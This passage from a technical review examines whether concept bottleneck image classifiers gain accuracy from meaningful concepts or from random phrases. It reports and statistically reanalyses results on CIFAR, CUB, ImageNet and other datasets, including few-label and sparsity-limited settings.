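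Schmalwasser and colleagues built curated models in several ways. Some learned their concepts from Broden, a separate collection of images with concept labels. Others used CLIP or an object detector to label the task's own images, with concept lists from ConceptNet, GPT-3.5 or the dataset's true labels. Each curated model had as many concepts as its source supplied, and they compared it with the random model with the same number of concepts.

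On all four datasets, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck as the number of random vectors grew, and the curated models "only marginally outperform" random vectors at equal size. CLIP's text encoder can't explain the result on CUB, where the random model used no text. Random vectors also did well even though the final layer had a penalty on large weights, which should make it harder to copy the probe exactly.

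However, the curated and random models in this comparison differ in how their concept layers were trained as well as in their concept lists, so a badly trained layer could hide the advantage of a good list. Tapli and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on two larger datasets, ImageNet100 (100 classes of objects and animals) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). Their linear CBM was equally accurate with GPT-3's concepts and with irrelevant ones, including letter strings.

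### Random phrases at budgets from 8 to 512

Wang and Paschke report the most detailed figures for a single dataset. They trained flat CBMs on CIFAR-10 with their random dictionary phrases, using the same CLIP model as Yan and colleagues, and repeated each experiment three times with different random seeds.

| Random phrases | Accuracy (%), mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63.46 ± 3.95 |
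| 16 | 72.02 ± 2.01 |
| 32 | 84.01 ± 0.55 |
| 64 | 89.78 ± 0.26 |
| 128 | 91.26 ± 0.10 |
| 256 | 92.25 ± 0.12 |
| 512 | 92.63 ± 0.06 |

Eight meaningless phrases are enough to classify almost two thirds of the images correctly. Doubling the list from 16 to 32 phrases adds 12 points, while doubling it from 256 to 512 adds only 0.4. The linear probe reached 94.59%, so any curated list could improve on 64 random phrases by at most about five points.

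Two papers can report very different accuracy gaps between curated and random concepts on the same dataset because they use different numbers of concepts. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues found a gap of 29 points with 4 concepts and 0.9 points with 512.

When the list is short, the standard deviations in the table can make a result look far more certain than it is, because three runs may happen to agree. Wang and Paschke published a second set of flat models on CIFAR-10 for another comparison, apparently with the same settings. With eight phrases, this set averaged 56.14%, seven points below the first, yet its standard deviation was only 0.06. With 64 phrases, the two averages were 89.78% and 89.68%, so the problem largely disappears as the list grows.

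### Measuring the gap with SIR

To put a number on the value of curated concepts, Wang and Paschke define the Semantic Improvement over Random Concepts (SIR), the relative accuracy gain of curated over random concepts at the same budget:

$$\text{SIR} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{sem}} - \text{acc}_{\text{rand}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{rand}}} \times 100\% .$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{sem}}$ is the accuracy with curated concepts and $\text{acc}_{\text{rand}}$ the accuracy with random ones. If a curated list reaches 66% and a random list 60%, the SIR is 6/60, or 10%.

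Their main curated list for flat models comes from LaBo, a 2023 method in which a language model proposes many concepts for each class and an algorithm picks a subset that is varied and informative about the classes. They tested it on five datasets. The two that are new here are UCF-101, which contains still frames from videos of 101 human actions, and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The budget was 60 concepts for CIFAR-10 and two per class for the other datasets.

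SIR has a ceiling. If the curated model can't beat the linear probe, its SIR can't exceed

$$\text{SIR}_{\max} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{probe}} - \text{acc}_{\text{rand}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{rand}}} \times 100\% .$$

On CIFAR-10, this is (94.59 − 89.20)/89.20, or about 6%. LaBo's SIR of 1.94% looks tiny on a scale that seems to run to 100%, but it is about a third of the possible maximum. A fairer figure for comparing datasets is the share of the available room that the curated list gains:

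$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{sem}} - \text{acc}_{\text{rand}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{probe}} - \text{acc}_{\text{rand}}} .$$

The accuracies and the SIR in the next table come from Wang and Paschke. The last two columns, which they do not report, are calculated from their accuracies.

| Dataset | Concepts | Random (%) | LaBo (%) | Probe (%) | SIR (%) | Ceiling (%) | Share of room (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
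| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 | 1.94 | 6.0 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 | 3.62 | 13.2 | 27 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 | 6.91 | 20.0 | 35 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 | 24.70 | 37.2 | 66 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 | 1.57 | 9.4 | 17 |

LaBo gains about a third of the available room for improvement on both UCF-101 and CIFAR-10. The SIR is more than three times as high on UCF-101, mostly because random phrases leave more room for improvement there, so SIR alone could overstate how much more concepts matter for recognising actions. CUB stands out on both SIR and the share of available room gained.

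A concept bottleneck model can exceed this ceiling. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, a model with 512 GPT-3 attributes reached 75.60% on the ImageNet animals, slightly above the 75.31% of a classifier trained directly on the image vectors. The ceiling is still a reasonable guide for the five datasets in the table, where every LaBo model is well below the probe.

### How solid is the large gap on CUB?

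The SIR of 24.70% on CUB is by far the largest for a flat model in these experiments, and it depends on a surprisingly weak random baseline. Wang and Paschke measured 52.23% accuracy with 400 random phrases. Yan and colleagues measured 64.79% with 512, and accuracy fell little when they halved the list. Both groups used the same CLIP model and the same kind of phrases.

The accuracies of the curated models agree much better across the two studies. Yan and colleagues reached 64.05% with 400 GPT-3 attributes, close to the 65.13% that LaBo reached in Wang and Paschke's study. If the random model in that study had reached, say, 62%, the SIR would have been 5%.

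The most obvious possible explanation is a difference in training. Yan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 passes through the training images. Wang and Paschke allowed up to 200 and stopped after five passes without a clear improvement in the validation loss. They also set aside a fifth of the training images for validation, which left about 24 photographs per species for training. If random lists need larger weights than curated ones, stopping early would reduce their accuracy more.

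Tuning could also explain part of the gap. Wang and Paschke optimised the settings of the LaBo model for each dataset, but they may not have done the same for the random model. No one has tested either explanation by training models on both lists to the same point, so it is hard to say how much of the 12.90-point gap would remain.

### Small gaps and the spread between runs

Outside CUB, several gaps are small enough that chance could produce them. On CIFAR-10, LaBo is 1.73 points ahead. The standard deviation over three runs is 1.18 points for the random model and 0.12 for LaBo, so the standard error of the difference is

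$$\sqrt{\frac{1.18^2 + 0.12^2}{3}} \approx 0.68 .$$

The gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. The threshold is about 4.2 standard errors under Welch's $t$-test, which compares the means of two groups with unequal spreads. It is this high because three runs per model give only rough estimates of the standard deviations. The same gap in standard errors would be fairly convincing with many runs.

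The same calculation gives 2.4 standard errors for TinyImageNet, 2.9 for CIFAR-100, 6.8 for UCF-101 and 11 for CUB. Only UCF-101 and CUB pass the test. The test covers only variation between runs, so it cannot show whether the random model on CUB trained properly.

Taken together, the small gaps are still unlikely to be chance. LaBo beats random phrases on all five datasets, which would happen about 3% of the time if each were equally likely to win on any dataset. GPT-3's attributes beat random phrases on seven of the eight datasets that Yan and colleagues tested with long lists. Curated concepts probably have a small advantage when the concept sets are large, but a gap of one or two points on a single dataset is weak evidence for it.

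On every dataset, the random model's standard deviation across runs is at least about twice LaBo's, probably because each run draws a new list of phrases and some lists happen to work better than others. Averaging over twenty or thirty random lists would give a much more reliable baseline, and it would take little compute because only the final layer needs training.

### Equal accuracy does not reveal how the curated model works

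Suppose that the gap is zero: a model with curated concepts and a model with random phrases both classify 93% of the images correctly. The high accuracy of the first model is then no evidence that it relies on what its concepts mean. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a model relies on meaning and $A$ the observation that it is 93% accurate. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid A)}{P(\text{not } M\mid A)} = \frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A\mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} .$$

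If a model that doesn't use meaning is just as likely to reach 93% accuracy as one that does, the first ratio on the right is 1, so observing the accuracy doesn't change the odds.

The accuracy gap between curated and random concept sets does not show whether the curated model relies on meaning, and even a gap of zero is no evidence that it doesn't. A CBM might recognise cats by "whiskers" and trucks by "wheels", with correct scores and sensible weights. A second model with random phrases might classify the same images equally well in some other way, but its success would not change the first model's weights.

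Wang and Paschke are fairly careful here, writing that a low SIR points to "potential leakage". Schmalwasser and colleagues also draw the narrower conclusion that accuracy can't establish whether the concept scores are faithful, and that one has to examine the concept layer directly. A SIR of zero does not measure leakage in the curated model.

A lower SIR also does not show that a model relies less on meaning than another model. Any concept list will have a low SIR if the random baseline's accuracy is already close to the probe's. A model with 512 well-scored curated concepts could therefore have a lower SIR than a model with eight carelessly scored ones.

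### What can produce a positive gap

Wang and Paschke interpret a high SIR as a sign of strong reliance on features relevant to the task. A positive gap shows that the curated list gave the final layer something the random list did not, at least under the training they used, but it doesn't show that this was the meaning of the concept names.

If we computed the text vectors for LaBo's 400 bird concepts and then shuffled the names, so that "hooked beak" labeled the vector for "yellow belly", the scores would not change. Accuracy would stay at 65.13% and the SIR at 24.70%, but almost every explanation the model gave would be wrong. The gap therefore depends on the vectors, and the names affect it only through the vectors they produced.

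The curated vectors could achieve higher accuracy by covering the image space better, if they lie along the directions in which bird photographs differ. But unnamed vectors along the same directions would do equally well, and one could find them by computing the directions of greatest variance in unlabelled bird photographs.

A concept set can be relevant to birds but have poor coverage, as the human-designed bird attributes and the colour phrases ending in "wings" suggest. Yan and colleagues also replaced GPT-3's pool of bird attributes with attributes that GPT-3 had written for the classes of ImageNet. With 32 concepts, accuracy on CUB was 60.41% with the ImageNet pool and 60.27% with the original pool. The ImageNet pool has some relevance because ImageNet includes many birds, but the list written for CUB's 200 species had no advantage over this more general one.

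#### Selection with the class labels

The other main source of a gap is selection. An algorithm that uses the class labels to choose 32 attributes from thousands can find the ones whose scores happen to separate the classes, whether or not their names explain why. Yan and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing their search with uniform sampling from the same GPT-3 pool:

| Concepts | CUB, uniform (%) | CUB, search (%) | CIFAR-100, uniform (%) | CIFAR-100, search (%) |
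|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.02 | 31.67 | 28.07 | 34.77 |
| 16 | 25.98 | 48.55 | 47.14 | 52.24 |
| 32 | 40.58 | 60.27 | 64.34 | 66.30 |

On CUB with 32 concepts, selection alone raises accuracy by nearly 20 points, although GPT-3 wrote the attributes in both lists. On CIFAR-100 the gain is two points. The selected attributes don't look much better to people. In a test on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of four-attribute lists and asked which would be more useful for telling the classes apart. The workers preferred the searched list in 31.6% of cases and the uniformly sampled list in 19.0%, and called the rest a tie.

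Choosing the attributes that fit the images best, measured by average CLIP score, gave 18.00% accuracy on CUB with 32 concepts, less than half the accuracy of uniform sampling. An attribute that fits every photograph of a bird is relevant but doesn't help tell species apart.

Selection would help random phrases too. If random phrases behaved like random directions in 512 dimensions, the cosine between one of them and a given weight vector of the probe would typically be about 0.04. The best of 30,000 such phrases would have a cosine of about 0.18 and capture about sixteen times as much of the weight vector's squared length as a typical phrase would. A label-guided search through a large pool of random phrases would therefore find some that work unusually well. None of the random baselines above were selected this way.

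#### Separating selection from content

Some evidence suggests that selection is not the whole explanation. Wang and Paschke also built flat CBMs with concepts from ConceptNet, ranked by the strength of their links in the graph without using the training images. These concepts beat random phrases by 1.95 points on CIFAR-10, 0.48 on CIFAR-100 and 2.29 on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-100 gain is well within the noise. The TinyImageNet gain is about five standard errors and larger than LaBo's gain of 1.08, even though LaBo's concepts had gone through a selection step.

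For another of their models, which arranges the concepts in a tree, the gain can be roughly split between the choice of pool and selection within it. On CUB, this model reached 47.08% with dictionary phrases, 57.54% with concepts drawn at random from a curated pool, and 65.79% with concepts that a sparse classifier had selected from that pool using the class labels. Moving from dictionary phrases to bird concepts added about ten points, and selecting among the bird concepts added about eight. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 76.46%, 81.25% and 92.26%, so selection accounted for more than two thirds of the gain. The figures come from separate experiments and the tree makes each concept count for more, so the proportions may well differ in a flat CBM.

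Yan and colleagues kept the selection method fixed and changed the pool. They asked GPT-3 for "useful" visual features of each bird species, then for "useless" ones, and ran the same search on both pools. With eight concepts, accuracy on CUB was 31.67% for the useful features and 19.64% for the useless ones. It was 5.85% when they asked for random visual features that would distinguish birds. So the content of the pool matters when very few concepts are used. But the last prompt was about birds in general, not each species, and it probably produced a smaller and less varied pool. Poor coverage could again explain the low accuracy.

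Two more controls would narrow the possible explanations. The first would run the same label-guided search on a large pool of random phrases, which would remove the advantage of selection. The second would draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the curated text vectors, which would keep most of their coverage but remove the individual concepts. If a curated list still clearly outperformed both after equally thorough training, its particular concepts would be a much more plausible explanation for its higher accuracy. Even then, the final layer could be using those concepts in ways that their names don't describe.

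### Beyond photographs

All of these replacement experiments classify images. The reasoning about vectors applies equally to sound or text, but the size of the gap between curated and random concepts depends on how the backbone arranges its inputs, which could be quite different in other domains. Wang and Paschke warn that CLIP matches words to pictures less reliably in specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging. Curated concepts might therefore lose much of their advantage over random ones in medical imaging, where a doctor would most want to read the explanation.

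Midavaine and colleagues tested post-hoc CBMs on audio. They used AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to sound, as the backbone and took concept names from three collections of sound labels. On UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises such as sirens and drilling, the original model reached 61.3% accuracy and a bottleneck built from text concepts reached 55.8%. On ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds, the original model reached 67.0%, the text bottleneck reached 28.0%, and a bottleneck that did not use the text encoder for its concepts reached 40.0%.

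These results include no random baseline, so the loss on ESC-50 is hard to interpret. The concept names may describe the sounds poorly, there may be too few of them, or their text vectors may be too close together. Testing a random list of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. If the random list scored above 28.0%, the number of concepts could not be the main problem, and the curated list would have a negative SIR.

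## Experiments with few or no training labels

The replacement experiments trained the final layer on a whole training set, which is enough data to find useful weights for almost any list of concepts. A list that already contains knowledge about the classes might help more when there is only one labelled image per class. Researchers have measured large gains for curated concepts in this setting, but apparently nobody has compared curated concepts with random ones.

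### LaBo with one image per class

The best-known results are for LaBo, which beat random phrases by 1 to 13 points when Wang and Paschke trained both on full datasets. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) compared LaBo with a linear probe instead. The experiments used a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14), usually 50 concepts per class, and 11 datasets, including ones of birds, food, aircraft, skin tumours and satellite photographs. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

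| Labelled images per class | Linear probe | LaBo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.69 | 63.35 |
| 2 | 65.13 | 68.10 |
| 4 | 72.33 | 72.08 |
| 8 | 77.38 | 76.19 |
| 16 | 81.53 | 79.11 |
| All | 87.38 | 85.72 |

On average, LaBo is nearly 12 points more accurate than the probe with one image per class, level with it with four, and slightly behind with more. The gap varies widely between datasets. With one image per class, LaBo reached 91.06% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.44% for the probe, but on flowers it reached 82.05%, compared with the probe's 88.06%. Much of what GPT-3 wrote about flowers isn't visible in a photograph, such as the fact that a daisy takes its name from the city of Barberton.

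"One image per class" also understates the number of labels used, because both methods used a separate labelled development set for tuning. For CUB, this set holds 2,000 photographs, or ten per species. The probe used it only to set the strength of a penalty, while LaBo used it to set the learning rate, batch size, concept selection and stopping point.

### How the starting weights link concepts to classes

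GPT-3 writes each phrase for a particular class, and LaBo builds that link into the final layer. The layer has an adjustable number $W_{yi}$ for each class $y$ and concept $i$. A softmax turns each class's numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\ell_y = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{W_{yi}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{W_{yj}}}\; s_i .$$

Training starts with $W_{yi} = 1$ if GPT-3 wrote phrase $i$ for class $y$, and $W_{yi} = 0$ otherwise. A class's own phrases therefore start with $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of any other phrase. If each class has $k$ phrases of its own, forming the set $C_y$, the total before training is

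$$\ell_y = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i + (e-1)\sum_{i\in C_y} s_i}{K + (e-1)k} .$$

The first sum and the denominator are the same for every class, so the untrained model predicts the class whose own phrases have the highest average score. For example, it labels a photograph a gull if the phrases for "gull" have the highest average score for that photograph.

This prior could well produce the gain. A linear probe has to estimate hundreds of weights per class from a single photograph, and if the only gull is standing on a beach, the probe cannot separate the bird from the sand. LaBo starts with extra weight on descriptions of gulls and the probe does not, so the comparison measures the value of knowing which text belongs to which class. A smaller number of weights can't explain the gain, because on most of the datasets LaBo has more concepts than the image vector has numbers.

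CLIP can also classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares an image with a prompt for each class name, such as "a photo of a gull", and picks the closest. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.87% accuracy on ImageNet for this method with the ViT-L/14 model. LaBo, which removes class names from its phrases, reached 51.09% with one labelled image per class and 72.60% with 16.

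Yang and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time. Random starting weights hurt accuracy most when there were few labelled images. Removing the softmax lowered the one-image average from 63.03% to 52.66% with the same phrases, about a point above the probe. Choosing each class's phrases at random from those GPT-3 had written for it, without LaBo's selection step, gave 59.24%. Yang and colleagues call this result "random", but it is not a random-concept control because every phrase still describes its class.

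The starting weights still affect the explanations after training on all the images, although they matter less for accuracy by then. Yang and colleagues took the five concepts with the largest weights for each class and asked people which of ten photographs of the class each concept described. People picked 24.0% of the photographs when training had started from the class-linked weights and 14.1% when it had started from random weights.

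### Better phrases help most when labels are scarce

The closest thing to a test of concept quality with few labels is a comparison of phrases from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The smallest model, Ada, has 2.7 billion parameters and the largest, Davinci, has 175 billion. These are LaBo's accuracies on ImageNet in percent, with the linear probe for reference.

| Labelled images per class | Phrases from Ada | Phrases from Davinci | Linear probe |
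|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.12 | 51.09 | 42.25 |
| 4 | 60.99 | 62.94 | 64.80 |
| 16 | 72.42 | 72.60 | 75.08 |
| All | 83.96 | 83.97 | 83.90 |

Davinci's phrases raise accuracy by eight points with one image per class but don't raise it with the full dataset. The training method is the same, so the difference must come from the text. This is good evidence that the content of a concept list matters more when labels are scarce. It doesn't establish that the model uses the phrases as descriptions, because a phrase could also help just by having a text vector close to the class name's.

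Relevant descriptions do not guarantee high accuracy, though. On CUB, with a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32) and one image per species, a linear layer on CLIP's scores for human-designed descriptions reached only 13.6%, compared with 28.4% for the probe and 35.1% for LaBo.

The gain does not require a language model either. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) built concepts from common adjectives and nouns that CLIP matched to pictures of each class. With one labelled image per class, it averaged 57.8% over ten datasets, compared with 51.8% for the probe and 63.0% for LaBo. Its gain over the probe was about half of LaBo's, but it also kept the class-linked starting weights when there were only one or two images per class.

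### The missing control

All of these concept lists relate to the classes. The obvious control is a list of random phrases tested with the same few labels, but there seems to be no published result for one. Recent papers mostly compare curated methods with one another. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares its model with linear classifiers and other CBMs. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) compares its model with the probe and LaBo when labels are few, but tests random concepts only when it limits the number of concepts per class. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports accuracy with 1 to 16 labelled images per class, but it extracts its concepts from all the training images, so its models depend on far more images than those 1 to 16 per class.

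The control could give each class 50 random phrases and LaBo's starting weights. The model would begin at about chance, since the random phrases assigned to "gull" would match images of gulls no better than images of hawks. After training on one image per class, it would probably do no better than the probe, because scores on random phrases can preserve the information in the image vector but add none about the classes. If so, curated concepts would have a much larger advantage here than they usually have with full data.

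Another useful experiment would keep GPT-3's phrases but swap the starting links, so that the phrases about gulls begin with extra weight for "hawk". The concept scores would be identical to LaBo's. If accuracy fell to the probe's level, that would mean the gain depends on the correct links. A small fall would suggest that the phrases simply cover the image space well.

### Concept labels as extra training data

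In the original CBMs, the extra information comes from people who label the concepts. Koh and colleagues found that, on the knee x-rays, a sequentially trained CBM using about a quarter of the data predicted the arthritis grade as well as a standard network using all of it.

The CBM needed fewer x-rays but more labels. Each x-ray had ten clinical ratings as well as a grade, so training on a quarter of the x-rays took $0.25 \times 11 = 2.75$ times as many labels as training on the full set with grades alone. This can still be worthwhile in medicine, as Koh and colleagues point out, because a new image may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an x-ray can add ratings with little extra effort. On CUB, the jointly trained CBM was only slightly more accurate than the standard network when data were scarce, so there was no comparable reduction in the data needed.

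Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple linear case. The input has $d$ dimensions, the $k$ concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the target is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Let $\rho$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the target. Excess error means the error beyond that of the best possible model. As the training set grows, the ratio of the excess errors satisfies

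$$\frac{\text{excess error of the CBM}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \le \frac{k/d+\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With 10 concepts, 500 input dimensions and a concept noise variance one tenth of the target's, the CBM has at most 11% of the standard model's excess error. If the two variances are equal, the limit rises to 51%. So concept labels save the most data when there are few concepts and people can label them reliably. The analysis assumes that the input affects the target only through the concepts. Ten random directions would almost never meet this condition, so the saving doesn't extend to random concepts.

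More recent work tries to reduce the number of concept labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) tests a model that combines CLIP's scores with human labels on 340 images of synthetic 3D shapes. The model reached a class F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.99, the same as a CBM with concept labels on every image. A CBM with the same small share of labels reached 0.94.

### Varying how informative the concepts are

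*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) introduces ConceptShapes, a family of synthetic datasets in which the experimenter controls how much the concepts reveal about the class. Each image contains two shapes, and the class is their combination, such as "triangle-rectangle". The five or nine yes-or-no concepts describe other features, including size, colour and stripes. For each class, some concepts appear with probability $s$ and the rest with probability $1-s$. At $s = 0.5$ the concepts are independent of the class, and at $s = 1$ the class determines all of them.

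Opsahl and Antun mainly tested hybrid models, which have a bottleneck and a second path around it. With $s = 0.98$ and 50 to 250 images per class, the hybrids were generally more accurate than both an ordinary network and a plain CBM. At $s = 0.5$ the hybrids did no worse than the ordinary network, presumably because they learned to ignore the useless concepts.

Accuracy rose with $s$ for every model, including the ordinary network, which received no concept labels. Raising $s$ also changes the images. If nearly all triangle-rectangle images have stripes, any network can use the stripes to recognise the class, so the rise doesn't measure the value of concept labels. The hybrids' lead over the ordinary network at a fixed $s$ is a better measure, but class information can pass around their bottleneck, so this measure may not apply to a real CBM.

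Setting $s = 0.5$ would cleanly test for leakage in a plain CBM. The true concepts then contain no information about the class, so any accuracy above chance must come from other information in the scores. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer generator that also controls the choice of concepts and the quality of their labels. It could supply the curated, irrelevant and shuffled concepts for a few-label comparison.

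### Random words in CLIP prompts

Random words also do well in zero-shot classification, which uses no labelled images and no final layer, but for a different reason. An earlier method added GPT-3's descriptions of each class to CLIP's prompts, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and scored each class by the average cosine similarity between the image and that class's prompts. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text.

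Every one of these prompts still contains the class name. Let $t_{yi}$ be the text vector of prompt $i$ for class $y$, scaled to length one, and let the image vector $z$ have length one as well. The average cosine over $n$ prompts is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z\cdot t_{yi} = z\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_{yi}\Big),$$

so the method compares the image with the average of the prompts' vectors. As a rough model, write $t_{yi} = u_y + r_i + \epsilon_{yi}$, where $u_y$ comes from the class name, $r_i$ from the random words, and $\epsilon_{yi}$ from the way the two interact in the text encoder. All classes use the same random words, so the $r_i$ add the same amount to every class's score and cannot change the prediction. Averaging shrinks the $\epsilon_{yi}$ and leaves a steadier estimate of what the class name contributes.

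Without class names, every class in Roth and colleagues' method would have the same prompts and the same score, and accuracy would fall to chance. A CBM with random phrases uses no class names and works because training on labelled images finds useful weights. The results on random projections explain why such weights exist. Roth and colleagues' method fits no weights, so its success can't be predicted from those results and isn't evidence for them.

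In another experiment, Roth and colleagues added random noise directly to the class vectors instead of adding random words to the prompts. Small amounts of noise left accuracy unchanged, but larger amounts lowered it. In a CBM, by contrast, purely random vectors can serve as the concepts.

CLIP does respond to the meaning of the added text. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of GPT-3 descriptions between classes, average accuracy fell to 55.03%, below that of class names alone. Adding a correct broad category, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle", raised accuracy to 58.96%, partly because the category clarifies ambiguous names such as "boxer".

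### Descriptions without the class name

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, classified images using only descriptions, without class names. Descriptions assigned to classes at random scored 0.08% on ImageNet, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Descriptions assigned by a language model scored 11.65%. On CUB, the figures were 0.43% and 3.47%. Meaning clearly helps in this setting, but the descriptions classify images poorly without labelled examples.

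Using labelled sample images to choose the descriptions raised accuracy to 50.10% on ImageNet and 41.53% on CUB. However, this method first uses the class names to pick three candidate classes for each image, and guessing randomly among them could score up to 33%.

LaBo's untrained final layer classifies images in nearly the same way as the classifier that scored 3.47% on CUB. With the same size of CLIP model, LaBo reached 35.1% after training on one image per species. The two use different sets of descriptions, but LaBo's starting weights probably classify poorly by themselves and help mainly by guiding what the final layer learns from the labelled images.

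Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for a difference that accuracy might not show. They removed the class names from several sets of descriptions, scored images on the remaining text, and checked whether each image kept the same nearest neighbours as in DINOv2, a separate image model. Random descriptions preserved far fewer of the neighbours than descriptions from a language model, although accuracy was comparable when the class names were included. The gap may partly reflect the number of descriptions, because the random sets share one pool across all classes while the language model writes new descriptions for each class. A larger random set should preserve distances better.

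### Concepts fitted to each image

Yamaguchi and colleagues' own model fits weights without labels. For each image, it retrieves the 2,048 closest phrases from a bank of about five million and uses sparse regression to approximate the image vector as a weighted sum of the phrases' text vectors. It then compares this approximation with the class names. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 54.28% over 12 datasets, compared with 53.73% for ordinary zero-shot CLIP.

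The algebra of random directions applies here. If the weighted sum reproduced the image vector exactly, the model would make the same predictions as CLIP, whatever the phrases meant. In principle, 2,048 random phrases could span all 512 dimensions. Accuracy close to CLIP's is therefore weak evidence that the retrieved phrases describe the image. A bank of random phrases would be a useful control, especially with a limit on the number of non-zero weights, since random phrases would probably need many more non-zero weights to approximate the image vector equally well.

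## Experiments that limit how many concepts each class may use

A classifier built on random concepts adds up many scores, each carrying little information about the class. Limiting the number of scores per class should therefore reduce accuracy more with random concepts than with curated ones, and several experiments confirm this. On the bird photographs of CUB, however, classifiers built on random concepts can stay accurate with five or fewer concepts per species, because the limit does not block every way that class information can reach the scores.

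### Why a sparse final layer should favour curated concepts

A final layer is sparse if most of its weights are zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, two arbitrary concept vectors combined to reproduce the probe's weight vector, (1, −1), exactly. If each class may use only one concept, the better of the two captures a tenth of the weight vector's squared length. A concept vector that points in nearly the same direction as the weight vector, such as (1, −0.8), captures 99% of the squared length by itself.

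The difference is just as large in high dimensions. Suppose the backbone outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers and the bottleneck has 1,024 random concept vectors. Together, the concept vectors can reproduce any linear probe, but the five closest to one of the probe's weight vectors capture only about 5% of that vector's squared length. A single curated concept with a cosine of 0.5 to the same weight vector would capture 25%.

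### Counting effective concepts

After proving that a random layer can copy a linear probe, Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models at the same Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class. For $C$ classes and $K$ concepts,

$$\text{NEC}(W) = \frac1C\sum_{y=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\{W_{yi}\neq 0\},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take three classes and four concepts:

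| Class | Webbed feet | Hooked beak | Barred tail | Flat face | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hawk | −2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Owl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The NEC is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2, although the concept budget $K$ is 4 and the model uses all four concepts across its classes. Every nonzero weight counts equally, regardless of sign or size, so a weight of 0.001 counts as much as a weight of 5. Because NEC is an average, some classes may use more concepts than the target.

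If the final layer is dense, meaning that every weight is non-zero, NEC equals $K$, and the only way to lower it is to shorten the concept list. For sparse layers, Srivastava and colleagues add an elastic-net penalty to the classification loss:

$$\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\Big].$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The absolute-value term makes some weights exactly zero, because a weight leaves zero only if a small change would reduce the classification loss by more than $\lambda\alpha$ times the size of the change. When $\lambda$ is large, the weight between a class and a concept whose scores are only weakly related to it stays at zero.

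To reach a target NEC, Srivastava and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$, which leaves very few non-zero weights, and lower it to 1/500 of its initial value in 50 steps, each about 12% below the last. This produces a series of weight matrices called a regularisation path. They choose the matrix whose NEC is closest to the target and then set its smallest weights to zero until it meets the target exactly. For CUB's 200 species, an NEC of 5 allows 1,000 non-zero weights.

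They call the resulting test accuracy ANEC-5, for accuracy at NEC = 5, and chose five because a person can easily inspect that many concepts. They also report the average accuracy at NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Researchers still compare models this way. For example, *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet with 10 concepts per class, more than twice its baseline's accuracy.

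### Random and curated concepts at NEC = 5

Srivastava and colleagues tested the metric together with a new model, VLG-CBM, which gets its concept labels from an object detector instead of from CLIP. They build it in four stages:

1. A language model lists visual features for each class.
2. For each training image, the detector Grounding DINO searches for the features listed for that image's class and draws a box around each one it finds. A concept gets the label 1 if the detector's confidence in a box exceeds 0.15, and 0 otherwise. Concepts that the detector never finds are dropped from the list.
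3. A linear concept layer learns to predict these labels from the backbone's vector. Some of its training images are crops that show only the contents of one box.
4. A sparse final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

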